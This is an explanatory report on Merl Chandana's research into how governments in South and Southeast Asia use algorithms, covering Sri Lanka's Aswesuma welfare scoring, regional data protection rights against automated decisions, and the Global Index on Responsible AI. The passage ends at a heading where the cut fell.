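# Merl Chandana's research on algorithmic decision-making by governments in South and Southeast Asia

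## Who Merl Chandana is and what a government algorithm looks like

Merl Chandana, who also publishes as Merl Syrex Chandana, is a researcher in Colombo who studies how governments in South and Southeast Asia handle data and algorithms. He leads the Data, Algorithms and Policy team at LIRNEasia, a think tank that works on technology policy and regulation across the Asia Pacific. Before LIRNEasia, he was an analyst in the Analytics Unit of Sri Lanka's Ministry of National Policies and Economic Affairs, according to LIRNEasia's *Merl Chandana* page.

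Some of his work involves building satellite maps of urban growth, poverty maps made partly from phone records, and datasets on household electricity use. The rest assesses what governments do, through a review of data protection laws and the Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI), which scores countries on their commitments and actions on responsible AI. He leads a regional team for the index. None of this work audits a system that a government already runs.

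LIRNEasia calls itself "pro-poor, pro-market". Its data team dates from 2013 and includes data scientists, lawyers and social scientists, according to LIRNEasia's *Data, Algorithms and Policy* page. Outside bodies fund particular projects. Canada's International Development Research Centre, a state-owned corporation, paid for LIRNEasia's *Social Safety Nets and the State of Poverty in Sri Lanka* (2023), and the Global Center on AI Governance paid for the team's report on responsible AI in Asia. The Asian Development Bank funded research on online job portals. The Lacuna Fund supported RECON-SL, an open dataset in which LIRNEasia combined electricity records, smart meter readings and survey answers from more than 4,000 Sri Lankan homes.

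### Rules, models and automated decisions

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of a computed rule, score or model to make an official decision or inform the person who makes it. The term includes many calculations that a clerk could do on paper.

The simplest kind of government algorithm is a fixed scoring rule. Officials decide in advance which facts count and how the points add up, and anyone who has the rule and the facts can recompute the result.

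A statistical procedure derives a trained model's weights from past data, and an official then consults the model's output. A common example in welfare is the proxy means test. Analysts take a survey that recorded both what households spend and what a visitor could see, such as the roof, the number of children and a refrigerator. They fit a regression that predicts spending from the visible things, then apply it to applicants whose spending nobody has measured. *Selection Criteria and Targeting the Poor for Poverty Reduction* (2023), a paper on Sri Lankan welfare, describes an early attempt there by Narayan and Yoshida, who built seven such models. With the cut-off at 25 per cent of the population, the models missed between 50 and 55 per cent of the people they were supposed to find.

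An automated decision is one with no human judgement in the individual case. This has nothing to do with how sophisticated the rule is. If a welfare registry stopped a family's payment the moment a car appeared under its name in another database, that would be an automated decision, though the rule is one line long. Conversely, an elaborate model may do no more than put a number in front of an official who is free to ignore it. (Whether the official ever does ignore it is another matter. Someone who signs whatever the score dictates is exercising judgement only on paper.)

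### Scoring a household for Aswesuma

Aswesuma, Sri Lanka's main cash welfare programme, uses a fixed scoring rule. The government introduced it in 2023 to replace an older scheme, Samurdhi, which relied on applicants' reported income and local officials' discretion. Aswesuma is only an illustration here, and the criticisms of it below come from the researchers named with them, not Chandana.

*Accessing Aswesuma* (Hülsen, Klas and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage allocation. The government first divides the money among the 25 districts by each one's share of national poverty in a 2019 household survey. It then ranks the households within each district by a deprivation score built from 22 indicators in six dimensions: education, health, economic level, assets, housing and family make-up. A 2019 version of the rule, *Methodology to Identify Low-Income Families for Welfare Benefit Payments*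 (The Gazette of the Democratic Socialist Republic of Sri Lanka, 2019), provided for a separate quota and cut-off in each district, so identical families in different districts could get different decisions.

The rule now in force is in The Gazette of the Democratic Socialist Republic of Sri Lanka's *Welfare Benefit Payment (Selection of Persons Eligible to Receive Payments) Regulations* (2022). Each indicator is a yes-or-no question: a household is either deprived on it (1) or not (0). Each also has a weight, which varies by district:

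weight of an indicator = 100 × ln(1/f) ÷ (the sum of ln(1/f) over all 22 indicators)

Here f stands for how common the deprivation is in that district's survey sample. The weights add up to 100, and a household's score is the sum of the weights of the indicators on which it is deprived.

The regulations define f in this formula as the *proportion* of people deprived, but their worked example, with four hypothetical families, uses the *number* of families. The choice reverses which deprivations weigh more. In a sample of 1,000 people where 900 lack one thing and 100 lack another, using proportions makes the rare deprivation weigh about 22 times as much as the common one, while using counts makes the common one weigh about one and a half times as much as the rare one. The regulations also state that common deprivations should weigh more, and *Selection Criteria and Targeting the Poor for Poverty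 Reduction* sets out the same method with counts, so "proportion" is probably a drafting slip. Still, a citizen who tried to check a score against the text of the law could get the weights reversed.

An invented household consists of a widow and her two children, aged 8 and 12, who rent a small brick house in a town. The weights (3.95, 6.25 and 7.89) come from the government's own hypothetical example, not from any real district.

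| Dimension | The invented family's answers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Nobody has passed the O-level examination (6.25); both children attend school (0) | 6.25 |
| Health | No chronic illness (0); no disability (0) | 0 |
| Economic level | Spending per head below the cut-off (3.95); income per head below the cut-off (6.25); under 60 units of electricity a month (3.95) | 14.15 |
| Assets | Does not own the home (3.95), another building (3.95), half an acre of highland (3.95), an acre of paddy (3.95), a vehicle (3.95), a boat or harvester (6.25), or livestock (7.89) | 33.89 |
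| Housing | Under 500 square feet (3.95); ordinary house, permanent materials, safe water, private toilet, electric light (all 0) | 3.95 |
| Family | Two dependants to one working-age adult (3.95); single parent (3.95) | 7.90 |
| **Total** | | **66.14** |

Suppose the district's cut-off is 64, another invented figure. The family qualifies, by about two points.

Old data could easily undo that. Suppose the district had 4 per cent of the country's poor in 2019 and has 6 per cent now. If places were allocated by the 2019 shares, the district would get 80,000 of the two million places rather than 120,000, and the cut-off would have to rise until only 80,000 families cleared it. At 68, the widow would be out, although nothing about her has changed. This is a real worry because the 2022 economic crisis did not hit everyone alike, and a formula based on 2019 shares would not reflect that. In its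 2023 study, LIRNEasia compared its own survey of about 10,000 households with the 2019 figures and found that poverty had tripled in towns, from 6 to 18 per cent, and had risen from 34 to 51 per cent on the plantation estates.

Wrong entries are another problem. If an enumerator sees a neighbour's three-wheeler outside the widow's house and records it as hers, the widow loses 3.95 points, drops to 62.19 and fails. The opposite error happens too. One data collector told LIRNEasia's researchers about a household that denied owning the vehicle parked outside, which a village official then confirmed was theirs. LIRNEasia recommended checking such answers against other government databases, including the vehicle register. That would catch some lies, but it would also carry over any mistakes in the register.

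A badly chosen indicator causes errors even when every answer is true. Hardly anyone in a town keeps five cows or twenty goats, so the livestock question gives nearly every urban family, poor or comfortable, the same 7.89 points. It doesn't help rank those families against each other, and it takes up weight that a more informative question could have had. An equally poor family in a nearby village, identical to the widow's except for half an acre of highland and twenty goats, would score 54.30 and get nothing.

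Researchers disagree about how to fix the list. In *Aswesuma*, a Verité Research article for a Colombo newspaper, Venya De Silva argued that a good indicator must be cheap to verify and hard to fake. Electricity use meets both tests because it appears on a bill, while self-reported income meets neither. De Silva would cut the 22 indicators to 10. Others have proposed using electricity alone, but simulations by Sri Lanka's Institute of Policy Studies, summarised in the Daily Mirror's *Recalibrating Aswesuma* (2025), found that this was worse at identifying vulnerable households than the full list. That result doesn't count against De Silva's proposal, which keeps ten indicators.

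As the law describes it, Aswesuma is only partly automated. Applicants sign a declaration, an enumerator may visit the home, and a committee of three local officials checks the answers and sends the Welfare Benefits Board the names of those it thinks eligible. Redress, which means having a wrong decision reviewed, corrected or compensated, begins with an appeal. Under the 2022 Gazette, a rejected applicant has ten days from publication of the list to object, and the commissioner then has up to ten weeks to pass the objection to an appeals committee. Ten days is not long to work out which of 22 answers went wrong. LIRNEasia urged the government to make the basis of its decisions clear to the public.

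### Who the formula leaves out

Before the first payments, LIRNEasia also used its own survey data to simulate how the formula would select two million families. The formula would have reached only 53 per cent of the families below the poverty line. It would have missed the other 47 per cent, about 940,000 families, and included roughly as many families above the line.

Later field evidence looks slightly worse. Hülsen and colleagues used a national survey of 6,850 households from November 2024 to March 2025 and found that 47 per cent of poor households were *receiving* Aswesuma. The share was 56 per cent on the estates, 46 per cent in rural areas and 44 per cent in towns.

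Coverage was lower, at 44 per cent, when Hülsen and colleagues counted households that were poor in several dimensions at once instead of those below the poverty line. This weakens one possible defence of the formula. A defender could argue that it is meant to find several kinds of deprivation rather than a shortage of money, so it shouldn't be judged by the poverty line, which is fair in principle. A better defence is that Aswesuma reached 48 per cent of the poorest fifth of households, while Samurdhi reached only 37 per cent in 2016.

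Why towns fare badly is less clear. Hülsen and colleagues suggest that the two land indicators favour farming households, but this is hard to reconcile with the scoring, which adds points for *lacking* land, as most townspeople do. The housing questions and the district shares seem likelier causes. A destitute family in town can still have brick walls, piped water and electric light, and Colombo's official poverty rate in 2019 was 2.3 per cent, the lowest in the country.

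People also miss out for reasons other than the formula. Some never applied, and in the first cycle officials failed to enumerate 374,527 applications, according to a Welfare Benefits Board figure cited in the Sunday Times' *Lost in the process of Aswesuma*. The budget also matters. In tests on the 2019 survey, *Selection Criteria and Targeting the Poor for Poverty Reduction* found that the same score missed 50.5 per cent of the poorest people when the programme covered a fifth of the population and 21.8 per cent when it covered two-fifths.

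The system is still changing. In August 2026 a parliamentary committee approved piloting new criteria, including job security and debt, in a few districts, according to Ada.lk's *අස්වැසුම නව නිර්ණායක මෙන්න* (roughly, "Here are the new Aswesuma criteria"). In October the Welfare Benefits Board finished the first part of a review of existing recipients. It removed 331,653 people and added 153,511, according to Daily FT's *Aswesuma re-certification removes 331,653, adds 153,511*, and again gave people ten days to appeal.

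### Chandana's publications

LIRNEasia's interest in algorithmic bias is older than most of the work below. Dias, Lokanathan and Wijeratne (2020) wrote a white paper for it on how bias in data and algorithms affects development problems, especially where the algorithms meet legal and social systems. Chandana was not one of its authors. The publications of his that bear most on government algorithms, apart from the review of data protection laws, are these:

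- **COVID-19 pandemic:** policy briefs on contact tracing, one of them advising public health officials on wearable devices. Final; posted on LIRNEasia's *Merl Chandana* author page.
- **2023:** *Using mobile call detail records (CDRs) and remote sensing data for spatial mapping of poverty*. Draft; posted on the same author page. Call detail records are a phone company's logs of when, where and between which numbers calls and messages were made, without their content.
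- **2025:** *Responsible AI in Asia*, the regional GIRAI report, by Chandana and Sukitha Bandaranayake. Ana Florido co-wrote the second part with them, and Anushka Jain and Aarushi Gupta of Digital Futures Lab wrote the India case study. Draft, open for public comment until 13 April 2025.
- **2025:** a study of poverty mapping with phone records and satellite data, which LIRNEasia credits to the Data, Algorithms and Policy team as a whole. Presented at an AI conference.

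## What data protection laws offer people subject to automated decisions

The welfare regulations allow Aswesuma applicants to appeal. Someone refused by a system without its own appeals procedure has to rely on general law, most obviously data protection law. *Beyond the Hype* (Chandana, Zaman and Rosadi, 2024) reviewed that law in five countries for EngageMedia, a nonprofit that promotes digital rights. Chandana wrote the chapters on Sri Lanka and Nepal. Sinta Dewi Rosadi, a legal scholar at the University of Padjadjaran, wrote those on Indonesia and the Philippines, and Nusrat Aditi Zaman of Digitally Right Limited wrote the one on Bangladesh.

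The three worked mainly from statutes, bills, AI strategies and existing literature. These sources can show what a person is entitled to ask for, but not whether anybody has asked or how the official responded. The review covers the law up to September 2024, and EngageMedia's *Report calls for realising responsible AI through data protection* still presents it as "Draft Zero", a working document open to comment.

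### Section 18 of Sri Lanka's law

Sri Lanka has the fuller of the two legal systems that Chandana covers. Its main statute, the Parliament of Sri Lanka's *Personal Data Protection Act, No. 9 of 2022* (2022), or PDPA, covers any processing of personal data. Processing includes plain arithmetic, according to the *Personal Data Protection Circular* (2026) from Sri Lanka's Data Protection Authority. The Act therefore covers fixed scoring rules as well as machine learning.

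Section 18 lets a person ask a "controller", the body that decides why and how to use the data, to review a decision based solely on automated processing. The decision must have had, or be likely to have, an "irreversible and continuous impact" on the person's legal rights and freedoms.

Even then, the right falls away in four situations: a written law authorises the decision, the data protection authority has authorised it, the person consented, or a contract between the two sides requires it. (The contract exemption doesn't extend to specially protected data, such as health records.)

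The welfare registry in the earlier example might stop a family's payment over a car that belongs to a stranger with a similar name. That decision is solely automated, but its impact may not count as both irreversible and continuous. Although the family loses the payment every month, the agency could restore it and make up the arrears, so its lawyers could argue that the impact is reversible. If the welfare regulations authorise the cross-check, the family has no right to a review at all. That exemption probably excludes a large share of what governments do from review, since agencies usually act under a statute or regulation.

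An agency could also avoid Section 18 by having a clerk sign the list of stopped payments, since the decision would arguably no longer be solely automated.

Section 15 may help the family more, because it requires a controller to correct inaccurate data. A correction would remove the car from the family's record but would not oblige the agency to reconsider the payment.

If the controller refuses a review, the person can appeal to the data protection authority, and from there to the Court of Appeal within 30 days. The authority decides only whether the refusal was lawful. The question of whether the family should have kept its money goes back to the agency.

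Chandana considered these restrictions on automated decisions less stringent than Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Article 22 begins with a prohibition and allows three exceptions. Chandana and colleagues summarise it as letting a person contest an automated decision and have a human intervene. Section 18 contains no prohibition and doesn't require a human to carry out the review, so a controller could apparently run the same program on the same data and report the same answer.

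The gap is narrower for government decisions than that comparison suggests, because Article 22 also exempts decisions authorised by law, provided that law supplies the safeguards. In Sri Lanka, the data protection authority sets the safeguards by rule, and Section 18(2) requires controllers making exempt decisions to follow them. A rule requiring notice and a human check would help the family with the phantom car more than the right to request a review.

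### The 2025 amendment

Parliament of Sri Lanka's *Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Act, No. 22 of 2025* (2025) extended the main clause of Section 18 to cover impacts on rights under the Constitution, as well as rights under any written law. The authority's circular gives equality and non-discrimination as examples of such rights. The change could help someone who gets a worse result from a model because of their language or religion, when no ordinary statute forbids it.

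The amendment also set a deadline for answering requests to review a decision. The 2022 Act had set one for people's requests to see, correct or erase their data, but not for review requests. Controllers must now answer both kinds within a month, which they can extend to three months. If they refuse, they must normally give reasons and tell the person about the right of appeal. The request is free unless the authority makes a rule allowing a fee.

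But the same clause made the grounds for refusal apply to Section 18. A controller may refuse a review on grounds that include national security, public order, an investigation under any written law, and "technical and operational feasibility". The last ground is especially worrying for algorithms because it could leave people with the least protection against the most opaque systems. An agency that bought a scoring system and can't see how it works might plausibly reply that a review isn't feasible.

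Wijayasuriya, the president's digital adviser, told Biometric Update that the revised Act defines procedures for seeking remedies against automated decision-making. The Act does set out a procedure, but the amendment kept all four exemptions and added no requirement for human review.

### A right without a start date

Nobody in Sri Lanka can use Section 18 yet. The government had set most of the Act to take effect on 18 March 2025, but four days before that date it postponed the start by six months, according to *PDPA enforcement to begin within a year from Jan. 2027* (Fernando, 2026). The 2025 amendment removed the statutory deadlines. When a petitioner challenged the delay, the Supreme Court declined to let the case proceed because the amendment had regularised the missed deadline, though the judges told the government to act promptly.

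The Gazette of Sri Lanka's *Order under subsection (3) of Section 1* (2026) finally set 1 January 2027 as the start date for Parts I and III, which contain the duties of controllers and of the contractors who process data for them. The order gives no date for Part II, which contains Section 18. The law firm Neelakandan's *Data Protection in Transition* (2026) points out that the penalties in Part VII won't apply in January either. According to its circular, the authority will investigate complaints and hear appeals only once the relevant provisions are in force. The ministry's secretary told Fernando that the plan was to make the Act operational within a year from January 2027.

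From January, Section 12 will require ministries to have procedures that help people exercise their Section 18 rights, even though people will not have those rights.

Impact assessments may matter more in 2027. Under Section 24, a controller planning a "systematic and extensive evaluation" of personal data, including profiling, must first assess how it will affect people's rights. A new welfare score would probably qualify. The 2022 Act required controllers to send each assessment to the authority, but since the amendment they need to do so only when the authority asks in writing. The amendment also repealed a procedure that let controllers consult the authority about a risk they couldn't reduce, after which the authority could order the processing to stop. The authority still has a general power to issue directives, but it must first learn about a risky system, and Section 24 doesn't require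 anyone to publish an assessment.

### Nepal and the other three countries

Nepal had no single data protection statute when Chandana reviewed its law. Chandana drew the rules from the Individual Privacy Act of 2018, the Privacy Regulation of 2020 and the Data Act of 2022, and found that none of them mentioned automated decisions. A Nepali in the position of the family wrongly recorded as owning a car would have no specific right to a review and no data protection procedure designed for one.

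Nepal's law is stricter than Sri Lanka's in one respect, because it has no "legitimate interest" ground, which in Sri Lanka lets a controller process data for its own lawful purposes without consent. Controllers in Nepal need another basis, such as consent, a legal obligation or the public interest. Chandana worried that the lack of this ground could hold back useful public projects, because officials often can't foresee every use of the data when they collect it.

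The table gives the position that Chandana and colleagues described in September 2024.

| Country | Main law | What a person could do about an automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka | PDPA, 2022 | Ask for a review, with wide exemptions; not in force |
| Nepal | Privacy Act, Privacy Regulation and Data Act | Nothing specific |
| Indonesia | Law No. 27 of 2022 | Object, if the decision has legal consequences or a significant impact |
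| Philippines | Data Privacy Act, 2012 | Receive advance notice, ask for information and, in limited circumstances, object |
| Bangladesh | Draft Act only | Nothing specific |

As written, Indonesia's threshold is much easier to meet than Sri Lanka's. Losing a welfare payment is surely a significant impact, whether or not the agency can reverse it. But Rosadi found that the law left unclear what remedy a person has after objecting, and recommended that the government specify it in the implementing regulations.

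The Philippine rules deal mostly with what happens before a decision. Controllers must tell people that they will be subject to automated decision-making and notify the National Privacy Commission that they use it. These notices could help outside researchers find out which systems exist. But as Rosadi observed, many people won't understand what they might object to until a decision has gone against them. The commission should therefore also establish a right to challenge the result.

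Bangladesh's draft data protection law mentioned automated means in its definition of processing but didn't define "automated". Zaman was more concerned about the draft's exemptions, which allowed officials to override a person's consent by citing national security or the public interest, without defining either term.

### Data minimisation and testing for bias

Data minimisation is the principle that no one may collect or use more personal data than they need for their purpose. It normally protects people. Chandana and colleagues argued that reading it narrowly could also hide discrimination, because an auditor can't compare how a system treats two groups without knowing who belongs to each.

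Suppose a welfare model assesses 1,000 families who all deserve help. Of these, 800 speak the majority language and 200 a minority language. Here are two ways the model could go wrong:

| | Majority families wrongly rejected | Minority families wrongly rejected | All families wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even errors | 112 of 800 (14%) | 28 of 200 (14%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |
| Uneven errors | 80 of 800 (10%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |

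In the second case, a deserving minority family is three times as likely to lose out. If the agency never recorded language, or deleted it as unnecessary, the auditor sees 14 per cent in both cases and can't tell the two models apart.

The law can permit the use of sensitive data for audits, and Sri Lanka's Act already seems to leave room for this. Section 7 limits data to what is necessary for the purpose, so an agency could name bias testing as one of its purposes from the start. An agency that didn't do so could still rely on Section 6, which treats later statistical or scientific research as compatible with the original purpose. Section 9 allows longer storage for the same uses. Ethnicity and other specially protected data must meet further conditions, and the data protection authority can make rules about them.

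The conflict is therefore mostly a matter of interpretation and, roughly as Chandana put it, arises if officials interpret the principle narrowly. They may well do so, because those sections don't settle whether an agency's check on its own model counts as "statistical purposes", and a cautious official who isn't sure will delete the column. The sections also don't require anyone to test for bias.

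An auditor can also keep the sensitive data out of the agency's files by asking a sample of families about their language and whether they got the benefit, then comparing the groups. Hülsen and colleagues similarly used a national household survey to compare Aswesuma's coverage in towns, villages and estates. Surveys cost money, and a small minority may supply too few answers for a reliable comparison. But a survey avoids building a central list of every applicant's ethnicity or religion, which is a serious advantage given how often governments in the region lose data.

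Nepal is an exception. Chandana found no explicit data minimisation rule there, so an agency could more easily keep the data it needs to test a model for bias. But if the test showed that the model was unfair, the people affected would have no specific right to challenge its decisions.

### When the state is at fault

Chandana and colleagues found that redress was particularly incomplete when a government had broken the rules. Indonesia's law sets criminal penalties for deliberate abuse of personal data and administrative sanctions for negligence, but Rosadi found no mechanism for holding government agents to account. A ransomware attack on the country's National Data Center affected at least 230 public agency servers, including the immigration system, but no public investigation or prosecution had followed when Rosadi wrote. The Philippines is an exception because its law punishes public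 officers more severely than other offenders.

Most of this evidence concerns leaked data, so it is weak evidence about how people fare when a decision is wrong. A ministry that escapes punishment for losing a database might still run a decent appeals system for welfare applicants. Aswesuma has an appeals system, though a rushed one. The leaks do suggest that people shouldn't count on the data protection regulator to act against a ministry.

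How well these laws protect people depends partly on who appoints the regulator. Zaman objected that Bangladesh's government would choose the chair and members of its Data Protection Board, which would then choose the auditors who check compliance. Indonesia's law required a regulator, but none was operating in September 2024. The review recommended selection on merit, staff outside the civil service and a separate budget, with Brazil's authority as a model.

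Chandana's Sri Lanka chapter doesn't apply this test to the country's data protection authority, which would struggle to pass it. Under the 2022 Act, the president appoints all five to seven board members, picks the chair and can remove the chair for stated reasons, though members must have professional expertise. President Anura Kumara Dissanayake is also Minister of Digital Economy and signed the July 2026 order in both capacities, so one person appoints the regulator, runs the ministry responsible for digital policy and decides when citizens' rights take effect. Zaman criticised the same structural weakness in Bangladesh, and the chapter should have criticised it in Sri Lanka, even though it doesn't prove that the board will be timid.

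### What Chandana recommended

Chandana advised Nepal's government to continue with its planned data protection framework and to write guidelines for individual sectors in the meantime. Few organisations there used AI, and Chandana reasoned that guidelines for hospitals or banks, for example, would explain the risks more concretely than a general law and be easier to revise.

Chandana's first recommendation for Sri Lanka was that the authority should issue guidance on what "original purposes", "legitimate interest" and the limits on keeping data mean when an organisation uses AI, and should use its powers under Section 18(2) to protect people subject to automated decisions. Such guidance wouldn't have the force of legislation, but it could keep pace with the technology. This looks like the most useful of Chandana's proposals, since so much of Section 18 and the bias-testing problem depends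 on how officials interpret a few phrases. The 2025 amendment gave the authority an express general power to issue guidelines, but the authority's August 2026 circular to public bodies mentions automated decisions only to describe the amendment.

Chandana also wanted the authority to help firms comply more cheaply by offering templates and automated tools, though this has little direct bearing on decisions by the state. Chandana's advice on Sri Lanka's national AI strategy is broader and more relevant to those decisions. The strategy, which followed a white paper in 2024, proposed a governance framework for managing the risks of AI. Chandana urged its drafters to examine AI, data protection and risks to individuals together, with help from experts and the sectors the strategy targets.

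The remaining recommendation was to build up the authority's expertise in AI. Without it, the staff would struggle to judge an impact assessment or a ministry's claim that a review isn't feasible. The authority has had a board since August 2023, but according to Fernando, in May 2026 the government had only recently recruited a director general for the authority's secretariat and was still filling the posts below that.

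## What the Global Index on Responsible AI shows about Asian governments

A government can control its own algorithms through data protection law, but it can also make agencies test a system before buying it, publish a list of the systems in use, or set up an office to hear complaints. The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) compares countries on commitments and actions like these. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, published the first edition in 2024 with scores for 138 countries and the second in July 2026 with scores for 135.

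Chandana's regional team helped gather the evidence for the index. According to LIRNEasia's *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024), the organization was one of two Asian hubs for the first edition. It supervised researchers in 15 countries and decided whether their work was good enough to go forward.

### How a country gets its score

Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2024), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024*, divided responsible AI into 19 thematic areas, including bias, impact assessments, public procurement, and access to remedy and redress. They grouped these into three dimensions: human rights, governance and national capacities. In each area they looked for three types of evidence, which they call pillars:

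- **Government frameworks:** national laws, regulations, policies, strategies or guidelines that deal with AI in that area.
- **Government actions:** steps to develop or carry out a framework, or official initiatives where no framework exists.
- **Non-state actors:** relevant work by universities, civil society groups and companies.

One researcher in each country answered 98 questions per area, or 1,862 in all, about the two years to November 2023. LIRNEasia's team checked each completed questionnaire from its 15 countries against guidelines and approved or rejected it. Separate reviewers then commented on the approved questionnaires, and LIRNEasia helped the researchers respond.

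To calculate a country's score, Adams and colleagues rated each of the 19 areas from 0 to 100 on each of the three pillars, then averaged the ratings for each pillar. They adjusted these averages for how well the country's institutions work, using World Bank and Freedom House data on topics including corruption, the rule of law and freedom of expression. They then added up the adjusted averages, giving each pillar a set weight.

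Here is how that might work for an invented Asian country. The numbers, including the weights, are made up, and the example assumes that the adjustment is a simple multiplication.

| | Government frameworks | Government actions | Non-state actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 19 areas | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Adjustment | × 0.6 | × 0.6 | × 0.8 |
| Adjusted average | 18 | 6 | 16 |
| Weight | 40% | 40% | 20% |
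| Points | 7.2 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

The country scores 12.8. A neighbour with the same evidence but stronger institutions, which give it an adjustment of 0.9 on every pillar, would score 18.0. Some of the gap between rich and poor countries may therefore reflect the general quality of their institutions rather than what they have done about AI.

The third pillar also means that a country's score reflects more than its government's work. In Pakistan, the independent Center for Human Rights published a report on algorithmic decisions as a threat to equality, which Adams and colleagues highlight as a good example. Such work counts in a country's favour even if officials ignore it. Adams and colleagues found that civil society and universities were raising performance on bias and discrimination in particular, so a respectable score in that area is weak evidence that ministries test their systems.

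### The regional study

Chandana and Bandaranayake used the first edition to examine their own region in LIRNEasia's *Responsible AI in Asia* (2025). The first part of their draft covers Asia's position in the index and the patterns within the region. They wrote the second part with Florido, who co-wrote the global report. It uses national case studies, including Jain and Gupta's on India, to examine good practice and gaps in governance. The third part covers developments likely to shape AI governance in Asia.

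The announcement of the draft includes no scores or recommendations, and LIRNEasia still lists the study as a draft on its team page. The results and recommendations below come from the Global Center and other researchers, so they aren't necessarily Chandana's conclusions.

### What governments have promised

Few governments had adopted the protections that matter most to people affected by government algorithms. Of the 138 countries in the index's first edition, 43 had a framework for AI impact assessments, 35 had one for redress and 24 had one for public procurement. These counts are generous because they include strategies and guidelines as well as laws. Most countries had no clear procedure for investigating complaints about AI, correcting errors or paying compensation.

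Some of the Asian examples that Adams and colleagues praise are also weaker than they sound. In the Philippines, they single out House Bill 7913, which would let people choose a human alternative to an AI system where suitable, get prompt human help when a system fails, and challenge its effects. This is close to the right that Rosadi thought Philippine law lacked, but it was only a bill. In India, they cite a petition to the Telangana High Court over the unregulated use of facial recognition, which an activist brought with help from the Internet Freedom Foundation. It is welcome that the court took up the case, but the example shows outsiders pressing a government rather than the government controlling its own systems.

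Chile offers a more practical model for agencies that buy algorithms. In standard bidding documents, its government asks suppliers to use statistical measures of fairness, analyse their models for bias and propose extra data protection. An Asian ministry that demanded all this before signing a contract would find it harder to claim later that it can't see how its scoring system works.

The second edition directly measures disclosure of government AI systems, which had no separate thematic area in the first, and makes AI in public services one of its five dimensions. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that this dimension was the weakest. While 58 per cent of countries had some framework on AI transparency, only 18 per cent, or about 24 of 135, required disclosure of the systems government itself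 uses.

Japan had the highest score in Asia at 55.66, followed by Kyrgyzstan (51.64), South Korea (47.69), Singapore (45.21) and China (43.58). The world average was about 35. Every South Asian country in the index, and every Southeast Asian country except Singapore, therefore scored below 43.58.

*AI Governance in South Asia* (Mohanty, 2026), which Chandana reviewed in draft, found that India, Sri Lanka, Bangladesh, Nepal and Bhutan had all published national AI strategies by 2025, at least as drafts, so a shortage of strategies does not explain the region's weakness. None had passed a separate AI law or had immediate plans to, and they rely instead on existing laws and voluntary guidelines. This fits the Global Center's wider finding that 78 per cent of the frameworks it counted in the Global South were non-binding, compared with 42 per cent in the Global North.

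A separate AI law isn't essential. A binding procurement rule or a good appeals procedure in the welfare regulations could do more for applicants than an AI act that nobody enforces. But applicants have little to rely on when an agency decides not to follow a voluntary guideline.

Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center, called for enforceable obligations, independent oversight, public disclosure, monitoring and accessible redress. Disclosure looks like the best place to start, since an overseer can't inspect a system it doesn't know about and a rejected applicant may not know there was a score to challenge. Independent oversight could be harder to achieve. In India, as Mohanty points out, the electronics and IT ministry is in charge of both developing and regulating AI. That gives the ministry a reason to be lenient with its own projects.

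### Whether the scores reward paperwork

The most serious worry about GIRAI is that a government can improve its score by publishing documents. Suppose the invented country above releases a new AI strategy that touches on nearly every topic, and its average for frameworks doubles from 30 to 60. Its total rises from 12.8 to 20.0, even though no agency has changed what it does. The adjustment for weak institutions shrinks this gain but doesn't remove it.

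Something similar seems to have happened with international cooperation, the highest-scoring area in the first edition. Many countries earned points there by citing their adoption of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and their commitment to carry it out. Since 193 states adopted the recommendation, adoption can hardly distinguish careful governments from careless ones.

Sri Lanka's data protection law is another case where the existence of a law could be misleading. Parliament passed it during the period the first edition covers, so a researcher could have accurately recorded that the right to a review in Section 18 had been enacted, although nobody can use it yet.

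This emphasis is common among AI governance indexes, which tend to concentrate on legal, regulatory and ethical matters, according to Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025). Adams and colleagues state that GIRAI doesn't measure how far actual AI systems meet responsible AI standards, or the quality of the frameworks and actions it counts. In the first edition, they used government actions as a rough sign of whether frameworks worked, together with the World Bank and Freedom House adjustments. Those adjustments are a poor substitute for measuring AI systems directly, because a country with honest courts can still have a bad welfare algorithm.

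The index's makers can also reply that it exposed the problem. About 39 per cent of countries in the first edition, or roughly 54, had a national AI strategy. Around 27 of those scored between 25 and 50, so having a strategy was not enough for a high score. *Why is global measurement important?*, from the Global Center on AI Governance, argues that tracking what countries do about their commitments shows where they need help. A low score is supposed to start a conversation with a government, which seems reasonable as long as nobody treats a high score as proof of good practice.

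The second edition deals with the criticism more directly by separating the existence of a framework from its implementation. The researchers found evidence of implementation in 55 per cent of the cases where a framework was active, and in 45 per cent in the Global South. Separating the two is an improvement, but budgets, consultations and new institutions all count as implementation. A ministry could fund an AI ethics office and hold consultations without checking how many eligible families its formula rejects.

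### Hidden systems and lone researchers

GIRAI's researchers can only record what they can find. If a ministry runs a model to flag welfare fraud and no researcher hears of it, the country's score is the same as if the model didn't exist. The second edition found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 of 135 countries, which is best treated as a minimum. Journalists and campaigners can expose misuse more easily where the press is free, so a country missing from the 35 may not have misused AI, or may have kept the misuse secret.

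The index also depends heavily on individual judgement. In the first edition, a single person answered nearly two thousand questions about a country, on subjects from children's rights to competition policy. Someone who knows data protection well might miss a circular on hospital procurement. Different hubs also did the first round of checking. IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia’s Results* reports that there were 16 hubs, and that IDFI, a Georgian organisation, covered Eastern Europe and Central Asia. If IDFI and LIRNEasia applied different standards of evidence, that would account for some of the differences between Asian countries' results.

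The index's makers relied on common guidelines and the second layer of reviewers to prevent this. For the second edition, they recruited researchers, coordinators and reviewers through an open call that drew more than 1,000 applicants, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). Better recruitment should help, but a more convincing check would be to have two people complete the questionnaire separately for the same country and publish how often they disagreed.

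Comparing total scores between the two editions is also risky, because the Global Center consulted regional experts and revised the framework. The pillars are now AI policy, civil society engagement and enabling conditions. A country whose score fell between 2024 and 2026 may simply have done worse on the new questions. The Global Center also compared how many topics each country's frameworks covered, which is more informative. The average in the Global South rose from 2.5 topics to 4.7.

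### How little anyone knows about results

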